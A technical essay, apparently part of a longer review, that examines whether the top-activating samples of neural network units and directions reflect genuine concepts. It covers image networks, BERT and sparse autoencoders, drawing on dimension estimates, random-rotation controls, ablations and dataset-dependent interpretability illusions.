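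Other methods give very different estimates. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applies eight estimators to 698 pictures of a sculpted face that differ only in lighting and two aspects of the camera position. The dimension should therefore be 3, but the estimates range from 3.5 to 25.7. For MNIST images of the digit 1, they range from 7.9 to 84.7. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses a diffusion model to estimate the dimension of MNIST as a whole and gets 97. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so *n*^(−1/*d*) is 0.21 if the dimension is 7 and 0.89 if it is 97. Whether MNIST counts as densely sampled therefore depends on which estimator is right. For ImageNet, even the lowest of Pope and colleagues' dimension estimates gives 0.58, so an ordinary photograph has no close neighbour in pixel space.

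Early convolutional layers are a partial exception because their units respond to only small patches. In AlexNet's first layer, each channel is applied to 11 by 11 pixel patches at about 3,000 positions per image. Ranking the ImageNet training set by such a channel therefore means choosing among almost four billion patches, many of which show much the same edge or area of sky. The layer also acts directly on the pixels, so the slope bound of 2.75 does not have to be multiplied by the bounds of other layers. Both premises are reasonable there, although the patches that activate a channel most tend to have high contrast and may be rarer than average. However, researchers rarely dispute what first-layer channels respond to, since they can look at the weights directly.

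### Distance between texts

The premises need restating for language models because text is made of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), with no intermediate values between them. Every function on a discrete set is continuous, since a small enough neighbourhood of any text contains only that text, so continuity alone doesn't constrain which texts activate a unit.

Distance between texts could instead be measured by counting edits. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a text's neighbourhood as all the texts made by adding one token to it, and treats each addition as a step of size 1. A unit's Lipschitz constant is then the largest change in activation that one added token can cause. That change may span the unit's entire range, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Xu and colleagues also extended texts with each of the 40 tokens that LLaMA-2-7B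 ranked most likely, and had the model score the results. By these scores, the texts became steadily less plausible as the rank of the added token fell, although all 40 were one step from the original.

Another option is to measure distance between embeddings, the vectors into which a language model first converts its tokens. The model is a continuous function of these vectors, so local slopes exist. In LLaMA-2-7B, Xu and colleagues measured how fast the prediction loss changed as a token's embedding moved. The slope was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens, with a few much larger exceptions. But no text corresponds to a slightly moved embedding. Replacing a token means jumping to another token's vector, and the slope at the starting point may poorly predict the effect of that jump.

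Text is also sparse when distance is measured in edits. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but even among sensible passages, few will have a neighbour one token away in a corpus, apart from copied passages, legal boilerplate and other fixed formulas. For ordinary text, "near" can be useful only in a representation space. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared distances between sentences in such a space, using BERT.

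### The shape of real peaks

Estimates of slope and density do not show how activation declines from an actual unit's peak. Wang and Ponce's searches over generated images do. For a unit *f* with peak image *I*\*, they found images at a chosen activation level *c* by adjusting the code *z* from which the generative model *G* produces an image:

$$\arg\min_z \; |f(G(z)) - c| + \beta \, D(G(z), I^*)$$

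The first term keeps the activation near *c*. The second depends on the perceptual distance *D* from the peak image. With a positive β, the search finds the image most similar to the peak image at that activation level, and with a negative β, the most different. They used 11 activation levels for each unit and repeated every kind of search 40 times, totaling 792,000 runs.

Wang and Ponce describe the units in the layer before the output, which have bell-shaped peaks, as locally isotropic radial basis functions. Units in the middle layers have much less regular peaks. Their activation drops quickly when the image changes in some directions, but the image can change a great deal in other directions with little effect on activation.

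Separate peaks were also less isolated in the middle layers. Wang and Ponce picture the peaks of mid-level units as connected by ridges. A mid-level unit's top samples could lie far apart along such a ridge, sharing whatever the unit responds to but differing in everything else, whereas near neighbours would not differ so much. The high-level units fit the continuity explanation better, if one peak is clearly the highest.

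Their earlier recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys showed a similar progression. The recordings covered V1, the first stage of visual processing there, and two later stages, V4 and the posterior inferior temporal cortex. At each recording site, an algorithm evolved images that made the neurons fire faster. The researchers then showed the monkey a grid of related images from a curved two-dimensional surface around the best one, and the resulting maps of firing rate were smooth. Wang and Ponce later drew contour lines on 90 of these maps and noted how far below the peak the contour was still a single closed loop, as it would be around a simple hill. The single hill extended further down at later stages (the correlation between stage and the level where it ended was −0.57), while V1 maps more often had several irregular peaks. Units in the artificial network showed nearly the same correlation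 with depth, −0.59.

Each map covers only a small surface around one peak, so a map with a single hill doesn't rule out other peaks elsewhere. The researchers also smoothed the maps to reduce noise, which could remove minor peaks. The network in this study was trained to resist adversarial changes, which directly discourages steep slopes, so an ordinary network's peaks may be rougher.

Wang and Ponce could not put into words how the image changed along most of the contours. One exception was a contour at 80% of the maximum, along which the colour of a round object moved through the hues while its shape stayed the same. They think the other changes were hard to describe because neurons combine several features, so that more of one can make up for less of another. If so, a short label such as "dog face" will leave out much of what keeps a unit active, even near its peak.

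### Different images with almost the same activations

An adversarial example is close to another input but produces a different output. *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (Li, Zhang and Malik, 2019) studies the opposite case, called a feature collision, in which very different images produce nearly the same activations.

Collisions occur because a ReLU layer replaces negative values with zero. If a change to the image moves a unit's value before this step from −2 to −50, the result is still zero. An image collides with a target image if it matches the target wherever the target's values are positive and stays at or below zero everywhere else. If the previous layer has *d* values and *N* units are positive for the target, matching them imposes only *N* equations. When *N* is smaller than *d*, the previous layer's activations can vary in at least *d* − *N* dimensions, within the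 limits that the other units set. The colliding activations form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and all of them produce the same activations in every later layer.

Li and colleagues searched for images whose activations lie approximately in such a region. On MNIST, they chose a 7 as the target, and one search that began from a different image produced five images that were clearly not sevens. They mixed these in random proportions to make 2,000 more, and the network classified every one as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0. The five images were on average about an eighth as far apart as two random MNIST images. For the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, the distances were 12% to 24% of the average distance between two photographs. By comparison, AlexNet's adversarial examples differ from their originals by less than 2% of that average.

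Many of these differences were fine-grained and hard to see, so Li and colleagues repeated the search using only combinations of patches from real photographs. In one case, they started with a picture of a church and found visibly different versions that all collided with a picture of a cleaver.

Two inputs can thus have almost equal activations on every unit in a layer without being near each other in pixel space. High activation on a single unit is an even less reliable sign of nearness, since only one value has to match. The effect comes from the activation function, so training on more data would not remove it, although training can change the size of the regions. However, an optimiser produced these images, as with adversarial examples. They show that a unit's strongest activators could be unlike each other, but they don't show how often a dataset contains such images.

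### Near-duplicates and late layers

Data can be much denser in some places than their average dimension suggests, such as in a burst of photographs of the same dog. Both premises hold for such near-duplicates, so the continuity explanation is probably right in those cases. This is easy to check for any display by comparing the pixel distances among the top samples with the usual distance from a photograph to its nearest neighbour. Filling a whole display this way takes a cluster of about nine near-duplicates, so removing duplicates before ranking would eliminate most such cases.

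The premises are also more plausible in the representation spaces of late layers. For a single unit, *L* is 1 there, and the data seem to occupy fewer dimensions. According to Pope and colleagues, Ansuini and co-authors found in 2019 that the intrinsic dimension of a network's features decreases in its late layers. *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024) likewise describes networks as mapping images to manifolds of much lower dimension than the input. If the dimension fell from 40 to 20, *n*^(−1/*d*) for the ImageNet photographs would fall from 0.70 to 0.50, and at 10 dimensions it would be 0.25. Near neighbours would then be clearly closer than other samples, as the continuity explanation requires.

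In pixel space, the data are too sparse around most photographs for the argument to hold, and there is no useful guarantee that the network is smooth. If a channel's top nine images show different dogs in different places, they are not near neighbours in pixel space, so smoothness there cannot explain why they all activate the channel strongly. They may well be neighbours in a late layer, but the network learned that arrangement, so only the weaker form of the continuity explanation still holds there.

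## Do random directions give top samples as coherent as those of single units?

One way to test whether a unit is special is to replace it with a random direction in the same layer, keeping the trained network and dataset fixed, and compare the top samples. If random directions give equally coherent samples, coherence is no reason to single out the unit. The network could still have learned something, because training also shaped the representation in which the random directions lie.

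### What the control holds fixed

A simple way to draw a random direction is to take one normally distributed number per unit and scale the resulting vector to length 1. In a layer with 256 units, a typical weight is about 0.06 and the largest is usually near 0.19, so the direction does not closely match any single unit. To replace all the units at once, researchers use a random rotation, a matrix *Q* whose rows are random directions at right angles to one another. The rotated layer's values for an image *x* are *Q*φ(*x*).

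Rotations preserve distances:

$$\|Q\phi(x) - Q\phi(y)\| = \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|$$

Rotating the activation space leaves the distances between images unchanged, and the rotated coordinates are as smooth as the units. If units have more coherent top samples than random directions, the difference must come from how the data lie relative to the units' axes.

### Rows of digits and photographs

Szegedy and colleagues made this comparison in their paper on adversarial examples. They ranked MNIST test images with a convolutional network and ImageNet validation images with AlexNet. For MNIST, they show the top images for four units and four random directions. They describe one unit's top images, a mix of 5s, 6s and 9s, as sharing a round stroke at the upper left, and one random direction's top images, all 2s, as sharing a loop at the lower left. They found the random directions "similarly interpretable"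 on both datasets and concluded that the units are no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer.

They judged this by looking at the rows, without a score or a blind comparison. Some of their descriptions are also so flexible that an observer could use them to find a shared property in many sets of digits. For example, they call one unit sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke".

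Even so, the result is plausible for MNIST. In a layer near the output, images of the same digit tend to lie close together. If *μ*_c is the average activation vector of class *c*, the value of an image from that class along a direction *v* is

$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle = \langle \mu_c, v \rangle + \langle \phi(x) - \mu_c, v \rangle$$

When the second term varies much less than the first differs between classes, the top samples all come from the class whose average lies furthest along *v*. The test set has about 1,000 images of each digit, more than enough to fill a row. Almost any direction would then have coherent top samples, which fits Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that the space, rather than the individual units, contains the semantic information.

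### Counting concept detectors under rotation

*Network Dissection* (2017) tests this conclusion by using a score to count the concepts that a layer's coordinates match before and after a rotation. If interpretable concepts appear in most directions, the rotation should change which concepts match, but not how many. If training aligns concepts with individual units, the number should fall.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give a longer account of the method. They combined several image collections into a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts of objects, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. For each unit *k*, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They then enlarged the unit's activation grid to the size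 of the image and compared the region above the threshold, *M*ₖ(*x*), with the region labelled as concept *c*, *L*_c(*x*):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because if the concept and the unit's region each cover 0.5% of the pixels, only about 8% of the unit's region has to fall on the concept, though chance would give 0.5%. A layer's score is the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

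The automatic labels agree fairly well with what people see in top samples. For interpretable units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, raters accepted the automatic label as a description of most of the top patches in 71% of votes, compared with 91% for labels written by people.

Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They also tried partial rotations, which turn the axes part of the way towards their random positions, and the count fell further as the rotation grew. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The count fell in both, and fell more in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

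The rotation removes no information, because the next layer can reverse it. To check this, Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier and retrained the layers above them. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original representation and 51.7% with a rotated one. The network could therefore use either set of axes about equally well, although people would find far fewer recognisable concepts on the rotated ones.

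Since a rotation leaves distances and Lipschitz constants unchanged, the 80% fall in the count is strong evidence against the claim that any smooth readout of the layer would look as meaningful as its units. However, the count is an imperfect measure of coherence because it includes only concepts in the labelled dataset and counts each concept once. If many rotated directions matched the same few concepts, the count would fall even if each direction had coherent top samples. The rotated layer also kept about a fifth of the original count, so a random direction sometimes matches a concept.

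Zhou and colleagues also compared the best unit for each of five concepts with the best rotated direction for the same concept. For most concepts, the unit had a higher score and more consistent top patches. For heads, the rotated direction's top patches looked highly consistent, but its score over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's. Someone who saw only the top patches might have judged the direction to be as good a head detector as the unit.

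### Removing a unit or a random direction

Concept matching doesn't show whether the network relies on its units more than on other directions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, tested this by removing one direction at a time. To remove a random direction, they rotated the representation, set one coordinate to zero and rotated it back. For a direction *v* of length 1, this amounts to

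$$\phi'(x) = \phi(x) - \langle \phi(x), v \rangle \, v$$

When *v* is the axis of a single unit, the formula sets that unit to zero and leaves the others alone.

One unit in a scene-recognition AlexNet had beds in its top nine images. Removing the unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. More than half of the units in the same layer caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

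Zhou and colleagues then compared units with random directions in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and a late layer of ResNet18. Removing a unit lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class clearly more than removing a random direction did. It also lowered overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that the researchers magnified the graph's scale 1,000 times to show it.

These results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over all classes. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Picking the worst-affected class exaggerates the damage somewhat, since with only 200 test images per class some large drops will occur by chance. But this applies to units and random directions alike, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. Information about particular classes seems to be more concentrated in single units of these layers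 than in random directions.

### Directions that beat single units

Units can be more interpretable than random directions without being the most interpretable directions in a layer. Several studies have found directions that are more interpretable than units, as judged by people or by similarity measures, but they fitted these directions to the data rather than drawing them at random.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, scored a direction by the average similarity between pairs of its top five images, using LPIPS, a similarity measure based on trained networks. In an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, they clustered the images' activation vectors and used the clusters to define directions. These directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units and directions from several other methods,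 including a sparse autoencoder.

This roughly fits the continuity explanation. If the method chooses a direction that points towards a dense cluster, the top samples should come from that cluster and therefore be neighbours in representation space. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between clusters and units in untrained networks, so at least some of the advantage does not require learning.

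They also tested the sum of activations for every pair of units in the layer. Most sums had less coherent top images than the better unit of the pair. This would be expected even if sums were typically as coherent as units, because each sum is compared with the better of two units. If the three scores were independent draws from the same distribution, the sum would score highest only a third of the time.

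Principal components are another alternative. The first is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to those before it. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared them with the units of AlexNet. For points along each direction, they found the image patches with the closest activations. They showed 22 participants these patches in the correct order and in a shuffled order, and asked which version changed coherently from left to right. On average, participants did better with principal components than with units in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

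This task measures whether people can follow a progression, not whether the top samples resemble each other. The patches at each point are also close to a common target by design. Principal components have high variance, so the points along them may be further apart, which could make the order easier to see.

The same study helps explain why random directions can look meaningful. Dey and colleagues found that 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, whereas it takes 2,782 of the layer's 4,096 units to account for that much. On average, the same 42 components also account for 80% of the variance along a random direction. Most random directions in the layer therefore rank images largely by different mixtures of a few dozen patterns.

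In a larger study that used the top samples themselves, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) collected 16,835 responses from 481 people. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a direction and nine contrasting images, then asked which of two further images belonged with the first nine. The researchers drew the first nine from the top 150, so the task covers more of the ranking than the top nine alone would. They compared 80 units in each of ResNet50 and VGG16 with directions found by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activations as sums of a few non-negative patterns.

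People did better with the fitted directions in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. But the method fitted ten directions to the 300 images that most activated each unit, then kept the one that was most often the strongest on those images. Some of the improvement could come from finding a coherent group within a mixed set of top samples. Testing random directions in the same layer would have shown how coherent top samples are without any fitting.

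### Sparse autoencoders and random directions

For language models, the newer question is whether SAE latents are better than random directions. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which determines what the latent contributes to the reconstruction. For an activation vector φ(*x*), the value of latent *j* and the reconstruction are

$$z_j = f(\langle w_j, \phi(x) \rangle + b_j), \qquad \hat{\phi}(x) = \sum_j z_j d_j + b$$

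where *f* keeps most latents at zero. The encoder vector *w*ⱼ decides which texts activate the latent, and the decoder vector *d*ⱼ is the direction it adds. A random-direction control for top samples therefore has to randomise *w*ⱼ.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared ordinary SAEs trained on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with partly random versions. One version fixed the encoder vectors at random values, and another did the same with the decoder vectors. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, let each decoder vector change during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting value stayed at 0.8 or more.

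To score a latent, Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 of its top-activating passages and asked for a short description. A second model used the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent, half of which do, at varying strengths. Guessing would score 0.5. Over 200 randomly chosen latents, the average was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. The researchers conclude that high scores on such tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not as a rejection of SAEs.

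The near-tie is weaker evidence about top samples than it appears, because the encoder determines the top samples, and the soft-frozen version's encoder was trained without the constraint placed on the decoder. The decoder vectors can also move further from their starting directions than "near random" suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the decoder vectors could move a long way towards a learned feature.

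The relevant control is the version with a frozen random encoder, in which only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Random directions in a trained language model thus sometimes produce passages that a short description fits, but much less often than ordinary SAE latents do. The control is not entirely random, since training still set each latent's activation threshold.

A different test gave a smaller gap. For concepts such as sentiment or a person's profession, Korznikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the single latent that best separated positive from negative examples. Average accuracy was 72% with the ordinary SAE and 64% with the random encoder. Each SAE had 73,728 latents to choose from, so some random directions would match a concept by chance. This test indicates how good the best directions are, but a sample of 200 latents is more informative about a typical direction.

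They also compared trained SAEs with completely random ones on CLIP, using ImageNet photographs that activated each latent at several levels. Some trained latents in the third and ninth layers showed clearer concepts than random latents. In the fifth and seventh layers, many trained latents were ambiguous and not always clearly different from random ones. This comparison, like Szegedy and colleagues', relied on looking at the images.

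### Why the results differ

Szegedy et al. and *Network Dissection* reached opposite conclusions about AlexNet, so a difference between architectures cannot be the main reason. Their different measures are a more likely one. Szegedy et al. looked only at the top-ranked images, where a random direction needs just a handful of similar images to look coherent. *Network Dissection* measures overlap with a concept across the whole dataset, so a direction scores lower if it activates on other things or misses examples of the concept. The rotated head detector did well on the first measure but less well on the second.

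Measures of coherence can also capture different kinds of similarity. Klindt and colleagues found that their cluster directions improved most over units when similarity meant matching colours, and least when it meant matching class labels. A direction's top samples can therefore look coherent even if the direction doesn't correspond to an object that anyone would name.

The coherence of a random direction's top samples also depends on the layer. In a late layer that separates the classes, random directions preserve much of that separation, as the MNIST example shows. An earlier layer may contain many patterns but no large, compact groups of images, which would make a random mixture of those patterns less likely to have coherent top samples.

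Whether training favours individual units depends partly on the architecture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a set of axes a privileged basis if something about the architecture encourages features to align with them. An activation function can do this because it acts on each unit separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first and then applying ReLU gives about (1.41, 0), so a rotation before ReLU is not equivalent to the same rotation after it. Between two linear layers, the second can undo any rotation of the first, so there is no obvious reason for training to favour one set of axes.

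*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) tests this by repeating the *Network Dissection* rotation on three ImageNet classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the number of interpretable units fell as the rotation grew. It stayed about the same in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU after each block, and rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point. Before rotation, these two networks had far fewer units that matched a concept than the ordinary ResNet-50, so removing the activation function seems to have taken away the units' advantage without making random directions as interpretable as the ordinary network's units.

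*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) examines whether later layers can learn to invert a random rotation, and concludes that the basis matters but that networks don't need a unique one to reach the same accuracy. *Toy Models of Superposition* also warns that features often fail to align with units even where the architecture encourages it. This would explain how fitted directions can give more coherent top samples than units, while units give more coherent ones than random directions.

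Training choices can weaken the alignment too. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found far fewer concept detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, although its accuracy was about the same. They suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. In the ablation study, removing any one unit did much less damage to particular classes when the fifth convolutional layer was trained with dropout, which randomly switched off half of its units at each step.

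The expected result of the random-direction control therefore depends on the layer. If units and random directions have equally coherent top samples in a layer where an activation function has just been applied to each unit, that would be evidence against a unit-specific explanation. In a layer where nothing distinguishes the unit axes from other directions, equal coherence is expected. A better test there is whether directions fitted to the activations, such as SAE latents, have more coherent top samples than random ones.

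## Do top samples come from one neighbourhood, and does their pattern survive a change of dataset?

Neuron 221 in BERT's last layer appears to detect song titles when its top samples are drawn from Quora questions. Three of the strongest activators are questions about the meaning of Eric Clapton's "Angel", a Johnny Cash song and Tears for Fears' "Mad World". In Wikipedia sentences, the top samples instead open with dates and recount events, such as Everton's talks about a new stadium in June 2006 or an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In sentences from novels, the top samples describe people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

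Bolukbasi and colleagues changed only the text between these rankings and kept the network the same. They call the effect an interpretability illusion because each corpus produces a clear pattern, but the patterns differ between corpora. If the neuron had learned to respond to song titles, song titles should rank near the top in any corpus that contains enough of them. The continuity explanation predicts only that the top samples within one corpus will be close together, and gives no reason to expect the same property in another corpus.

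### Ten sentences at a time

The experiment used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset (QNLI), a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every sentence, and the researchers used the marker's 768 final-layer values as the sentence's vector. They then ranked the sentences in each corpus by their values along randomly chosen neurons and random directions.

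Two of the six annotators judged each set of ten sentences. They looked for a shared property, which could be a topic, a phrase or something structural such as similar length. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether it contained top samples or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
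|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top samples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top samples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

With so few sets, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 6% to 31% for random sentences. The gap between top samples and random sentences is large enough to be reliable, but neurons and random directions could differ by a fair amount. It would not be surprising if they were nearly equal, because a BERT layer, unlike the convolutional layers where units did better than random directions, does not end with an activation function such as ReLU. There is therefore little to favour the neurons' axes over other directions.

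Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This average may rest on fewer than 25 neurons, because the counts for the separate corpora add up to exactly 25, which suggests that the 25 "neurons" in the table are pairings of a neuron with a corpus. The paper also provides no baseline for how many patterns annotators would find within a single corpus. They might have written down two different patterns for the same neuron even if its top samples had come from two halves of the Quora corpus. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 per set for one to 1.6 for another. Annotator inconsistency could therefore explain part of the average, although it does not easily explain the result for neuron 221.

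### The locality score

To find out whether the patterns come from near neighbours, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared two sets of similarities for each direction. They first found the ten nearest neighbours of each top sentence in its corpus and recorded the dot product between the sentence and each neighbour. They then recorded the dot products among the top sentences themselves. The dot product can stand in for distance here because

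$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\langle x, y\rangle$$

and most of BERT's sentence vectors have nearly the same length, so a larger dot product means a smaller distance.

Each set of dot products gives a histogram. If *A* and *B* are the regions under the two histograms, the locality score is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{locality score} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

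The score is the same intersection over union that *Network Dissection* applies to image regions. It is 1 when the histograms coincide, which happens if the top sentences are as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours, and 0 when the histograms do not overlap.

The average score was 0.026 for directions that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for those they found meaningless (*p* = 0.0004). Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come mainly from local geometry, meaning clusters of similar sentences.

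The scores support a weaker conclusion, that the top samples in a typical meaningful direction are not all near neighbours of one peak. For two histograms of equal size, a score of 0.026 means that only about 5% of their contents overlap, and 0.010 means about 2%, so the top sentences are much further from one another than from their nearest neighbours. They could still belong to one broad cluster. A cluster of 5,000 mathematics questions could supply all ten top samples, with hardly any of them among each other's ten nearest neighbours. The score also depends on bin width, since narrow bins make small samples overlap less.

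The paper plots how far apart top sentences are, compared with nearest neighbours and random sentences, for only two neurons. For neuron 65, which annotators found meaningful, the distances among top Quora sentences overlap considerably with those to nearest neighbours. For neuron 44, which they found meaningless, the top sentences are about as far apart as random ones. Measuring how much the distances among top sentences overlap with those among random sentences, for every direction, would show whether meaningful top samples typically come from a broad cluster.

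The paper also doesn't explain which sets it counted as meaningless. Only three of the 58 sets of top samples were rejected by both annotators, one from Quora and two from the novels. In the random Wikipedia sample, the annotators agreed on a pattern in all 11 sets, yet the paper reports an average of 0.016 for meaningless directions there. If that average included sets of random sentences, a gap between the meaningful and meaningless groups would be unsurprising, because random sentences are already far apart. Within single corpora, the difference between the groups was clear for Quora (*p* = 0.009) and the novels (*p* = 0.014), but not for the two Wikipedia corpora (0.090 and 0.064).

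Even a high score could not distinguish a local concept from a global one. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that a direction whose meaning changes between corpora cannot come from a global concept. The change rules out a single global concept, but not a mixture of several. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how such mixtures arise when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features' directions overlap and reading one feature also picks up others. If neuron 221 added up contributions from quoted titles, dates and small physical actions, its top samples in each corpus would come from whichever was strongest there, and each label would describe part of what the neuron learned.

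### Why the top samples are outliers

The continuity explanation pictures a peak surrounded by data. A linear direction has its highest values at the edge of the data instead. Suppose a sentence's vector *x* is a weighted average of other sentences' vectors *y*ᵢ, with positive weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1. Then

$$\langle x, v\rangle = \sum_i w_i \langle y_i, v\rangle \le \max_i \langle y_i, v\rangle$$

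so at least one of the others scores as high as *x* or higher. A sentence in the interior of the cloud can never be the sole top sample of any direction.

Distance from the centre matters even among sentences at the edge. If μ is the average vector of the corpus, *v* has length 1 and θ is the angle between *x* − μ and *v*, then

$$\langle x, v\rangle = \langle \mu, v\rangle + \|x-\mu\|\cos\theta$$

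The first term is the same for every sentence. In 768 dimensions, the cosine with a random direction is usually within a few hundredths of zero. To reach the top ten of Quora's 164,246 questions, a sentence at an ordinary distance from the centre needs a cosine of about 0.14. A sentence 20% further out needs only about 0.115, so it is roughly 11 times as likely to reach the top ten. A sentence twice as far out is roughly 450 times as likely.

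The same effect is known from search systems that rank stored items by their dot product with a query. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search*, ran 1,000 queries on each of four datasets and found that the 5% of items with the longest vectors filled between 87.5% and 100% of the top-ten places. Even in a music dataset where the longest 5% began at only 1.16 times the median length, they took 89.5% of the places. In a simple model, an advantage of that size wins a single comparison only 56% of the time, but a top sample has to beat nearly every other item, so small advantages accumulate.

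Liu and colleagues found that the longest image vectors filled more of the top places in the full ImageNet set than in random subsets of it. This complicates the density premise. Adding data brings each point's neighbours closer, but it can also add points that are more extreme along a linear direction, where neighbours may be scarce.

In BERT, a sentence's distance from the rest of the corpus strongly affects whether it becomes a top sample. The most distant 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places across the 768 neurons. The three questions with the largest average distance to the others were about a Snoop Dogg lyric (a top sample for 56 neurons), a Noel Gallagher song (40) and the television series *Skins* (32). Vector length is not the main cause, since the lengths barely vary and Bolukbasi and colleagues found mostly the same top sentences after making them equal.

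All three contain doubled quotation marks, probably left over from the data file's format, and so do the questions about songs that neuron 221 ranked highest. The label "song titles" may therefore reflect what is unusual in the Quora file as much as it describes the neuron. Outliers also make neurons look more distinct than they are. Annotators saw some sentences for several directions, and the 7,680 top-ten places contained only 4,551 different sentences.

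These results count against the idea that a neuron's peak lies in a densely populated region. They do not exclude a small, tight cluster far from everything else, because the researchers measured the average distance to the whole corpus, not to the nearest neighbours. Questions with doubled quotation marks could form such a cluster. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% and then 10% of sentences, so outliers do not account for the whole illusion. But removing them gives the data a new edge, and the top samples for linear directions will again lie there. The edge also need not be thinly populated. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024), a paper on nearest-neighbour search, notes that random data in many dimensions have most of their mass near the boundary.

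### Four corpora in different places

The pattern changes between corpora because the four corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's space. The evidence for this separation is that a linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a direction in one region may therefore have nothing in common with those furthest along it in another.

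The corpora also differ in how strongly their top sentences activate the same neuron. For each neuron and each pair of corpora, the researchers compared the ranges of the top ten activations, which overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one corpus scored higher than those from the other. Merging the two corpora would then produce a top ten drawn entirely from one of them, and anyone using the merged data would miss the other's pattern.

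*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that the neurons it studies may not be subject to the illusion. These neurons each promote one particular next word, and their top prompts come from at least two of the collections that make up the Pile, a large mixed text dataset. A pattern found in two collections is better evidence than one confined to a single source, but requiring only two is a weak test when the dataset contains many. The paper concedes that a neuron might reach its maximum in only one kind of text.

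Some directions in BERT keep part of their meaning across the four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. In Quora, for example, the word "quick" becomes steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rises. Depending on the corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady rise or fall, compared with the 1.7% expected if the five groups were ordered randomly.

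For about 1.6% of pairs, some 11,000 in total, the token's frequency rose in all four corpora or fell in all four. Based on the single-corpus rates, this would happen for only about 0.06% of pairs if the trends in the four corpora were unrelated, so the observed rate is about 25 times what we would expect. The tokens that change most consistently include the quotation mark, "can", "is", "was" and "she", and few of them name a topic. A steady trend can also be slight, because even small differences in frequency are detectable with five large groups.

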